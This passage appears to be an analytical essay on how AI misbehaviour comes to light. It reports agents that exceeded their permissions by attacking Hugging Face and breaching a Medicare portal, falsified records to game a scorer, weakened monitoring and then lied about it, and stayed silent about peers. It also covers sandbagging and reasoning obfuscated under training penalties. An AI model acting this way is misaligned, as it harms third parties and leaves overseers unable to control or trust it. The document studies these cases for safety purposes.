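Being able to train the models helped the investigators most. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model regained its full performance. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a routine precaution because it can remove sandbagging even when developers don't know which models are doing it. They warn that models with passwords may be easier to correct than ones that underperform for reasons of their own. The experiment involved only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from an easier practice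 round, so it can't show how often such audits succeed.

### 1,200 agents and no informant

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, and meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

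OpenAI traced the practice back to May in its own technical account, which allows a fairly complete timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a file | None |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the resulting message board, and agents going online without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
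| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded an internal server, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in files the agents had stored matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

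Staff who could have stopped the test knew about the message board 46 days after the first note. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand why it mattered in early July. The early warnings, like the warehouse clerk's report in the invented fraud, reached people who didn't act on them.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, a comparison of the two companies' records showed that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

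Nearly all of these discoveries began with a side effect of what the agents were doing, such as odd network traffic or an overloaded server. None began with an agent contradicting itself or with a tip from another agent. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found only between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, others saw no obvious way to do it, and a few took their concerns to the message board instead. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but didn't report it.

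Machiavelli would have expected someone to betray a plot with 700 members. If the 700 attackers had decided independently, the absence of any report would suggest that each had less than about a 0.4 percent chance of making one, because at that rate there would be only about a 6 percent chance that none of them did. But about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single model, so their choices may have been more like one decision repeated hundreds of times. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which may also have mattered. A different model might report its peers much more readily.

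### Whom the agents were trying to fool

The attack was mostly an attempt to cheat on a test. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right final answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

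METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7 percent falsified some entries, although every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that read the records, but OpenAI hadn't set one up.

The agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, and only weakly when they did. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face. One agent submitted a malicious change to the company's code and labelled it temporary diagnostics.

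METR could distinguish these motives because the agents wrote out their reasoning before acting. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". Agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and one guessed that nobody was recording it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on what models write in their reasoning. The investigators therefore had something close to a private record of the agents' motives, which the SEC's examiners never had for Madoff.

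Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The records often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these AI readers summarised the mislabelled code without making clear that it was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, said the first may have overstated the problem. The readers also missed some falsified records, including those of the agent that had started the message board, so 7 percent is probably an underestimate. METR saw no sign that the readers were lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

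Some of this behaviour may have come from cheating that OpenAI had missed earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how training sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for finishing the task. Getting away with fraud may tempt an employee to try again, but rewarding an AI during training directly strengthens whatever tendencies led it to cheat.

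### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing the agency in charge of Medicare. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The public learned of the breach later that month.

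There is no sign that the agent tried to mislead anyone. It broke in, took what it found useful and left a complete record of what it did. The 83 days before OpenAI's email were therefore the time people took to look at the record and pass on what they found. Similarly, research found traces of EPO in Armstrong's stored samples years after he gave them. Old records become more useful once someone has a reason to search them, and OpenAI's reason was probably the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier.

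Outside researchers found another case without OpenAI's help. In early September, they reported about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild some pages that no longer existed. As in the Medicare case, the evidence survived in a record that someone else kept.

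### An agent that denied what it had done

In October, OpenAI disclosed an incident that is closer to an ordinary lie. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Both cases happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't rank them among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

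OpenAI could tell that the denial was false only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done. But the contradiction between the denial and that evidence doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. It may have lied to avoid correction, lost track of its earlier actions, or produced the kind of answer a well-behaved assistant would give. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

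Whether this counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intention. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that doesn't. They call a signal deceptive if the person who receives it forms a belief that differs from the AI's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the AI. This excludes a model that invents a fact by mistake and gains nothing from it. But applying the definition still requires knowing what the AI believed.

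The table sorts the conduct in these incidents by whether it could have misled people:

| Conduct | Who or what it might have misled | Was it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Mostly nobody | Mainly plain misbehaviour |
| Falsifying records of actions | An automated scorer | An attempt, but aimed at a program |
| Labelling malicious code as diagnostics | Hugging Face's staff | Yes, on a small scale |
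| Breaking into the Medicare portal | Nobody, as far as we know | No |
| Denying having weakened the monitoring | OpenAI's staff | Yes, if the agent knew the denial was false |

These incidents are much better evidence of how long AI misbehaviour can go unnoticed than of how long an AI can keep up a lie, because none of them amounts to an AI scheming against its overseers over a long period.

### When the visible signs disappear

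The METR investigation depended on agents that reasoned openly about cheating, and overseers can destroy that kind of evidence by penalising agents for such reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. The model then discussed cheating openly much less often, but it went on cheating and hid this in its reasoning.

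Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have thought the training was a great success. This is a real example of what Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Training penalised the model for mentioning its cheating, so it mentioned cheating less, without needing to plan any concealment. The loan model that Smith and colleagues discuss similarly learned to express a bias without naming anyone's nationality. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

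Written reasoning can become less informative for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra, a later model than those in the Hugging Face attack, showed a substantial decline in how much its reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. If a group of Astra agents attacked another company, investigators might know what the agents had done but have much more trouble finding out why.

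Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models recognised tests and changed their behaviour as a result. Recognising a test is not itself deceptive, and a model may behave well both in tests and outside them. But if it behaves differently outside them, repeating the test won't reveal this, just as more urine tests didn't reveal the use of a drug they couldn't detect.

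### Why detectors are hard to check

If behaviour and written reasoning both become less reliable, overseers will depend more on detectors that read a model's internal activity. Smith and colleagues object that most of the examples available for testing such detectors are too ambiguous.

Misleading behaviour comes in several kinds. A stick insect misleads birds with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees a certain phrase may be more like the opossum, as may one that hides its abilities depending on whether it is given a password. A detector that catches such models may have learned to recognise a reflex rather than strategic deception.

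Many other examples come from asking models to play a part. One published test tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a hidden facility under the White House. If the model denies that the facility exists, it may be trying to deceive someone or playing the role it was given. Instructions can also change what a model takes to be true, so a model that says opposite things in two conversations may have been honest in both.

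Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 examples of deception, and it flags 70. Unknown to them, 60 of the examples are reflexes and only 40 are strategic. The detector may have caught all 40 strategic cases and 30 reflexes, or all 60 reflexes and only 10 strategic cases. Its success rate against strategic deception, the kind that matters, could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent, and collecting more examples with the same mix wouldn't narrow the range.

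Smith and colleagues think several ways around the problem are worth trying but probably insufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, or collect examples from real use. They could also train models to deceive, as in the auditing experiments, or hope that detectors that work on simple cases will also work on complicated ones.

The objection applies mainly to finding hidden motives. People could see that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could stop the test, without knowing whether the agents were strategic deceivers. But when an AI with hidden motives has so far behaved well, there is no misconduct to find, and a detector of motives may be the only way to expose those motives.

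### Only the cases that came out

An incident becomes known only if someone finds it and someone publishes it, and publication isn't automatic. OpenAI's officials knew about the posts on the German wiki for weeks before the public did, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that US transparency laws at the time wouldn't have covered these events. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

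Conspicuous behaviour is more likely to be noticed in the first place. Agents that overload a server, attack a company that has its own security staff or make 17,000 posts on an abandoned website are likely to attract attention, while an agent that quietly altered one result probably wouldn't. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back through old records, so less conspicuous cases may still be in the records of companies that haven't looked.

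The time these cases took to come out is also weak evidence of how long an AI deception could last. OpenAI recognised each of the dated ones within about ten weeks, while the median workplace fraud lasts 12 months, but these agents hardly tried to hide from people. The cases also cover too short a period to include any long deceptions. A three-year deception that began in 2026 can't appear in statistics until 2029.

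Companies could estimate how many deceptions they miss by planting fake ones. Suppose a company secretly adds 50 fake cases to the records its reviewers search, and the reviewers find 30 of the fakes and 12 real cases. If real cases are as easy to find as fake ones, the reviewers are catching 60 percent of them, so there are about 20 real cases in total. If real cases are half as easy to find, there are about 40. The estimate is least certain for skilled deceivers, because the designers of the fakes can only imitate methods they have thought of.
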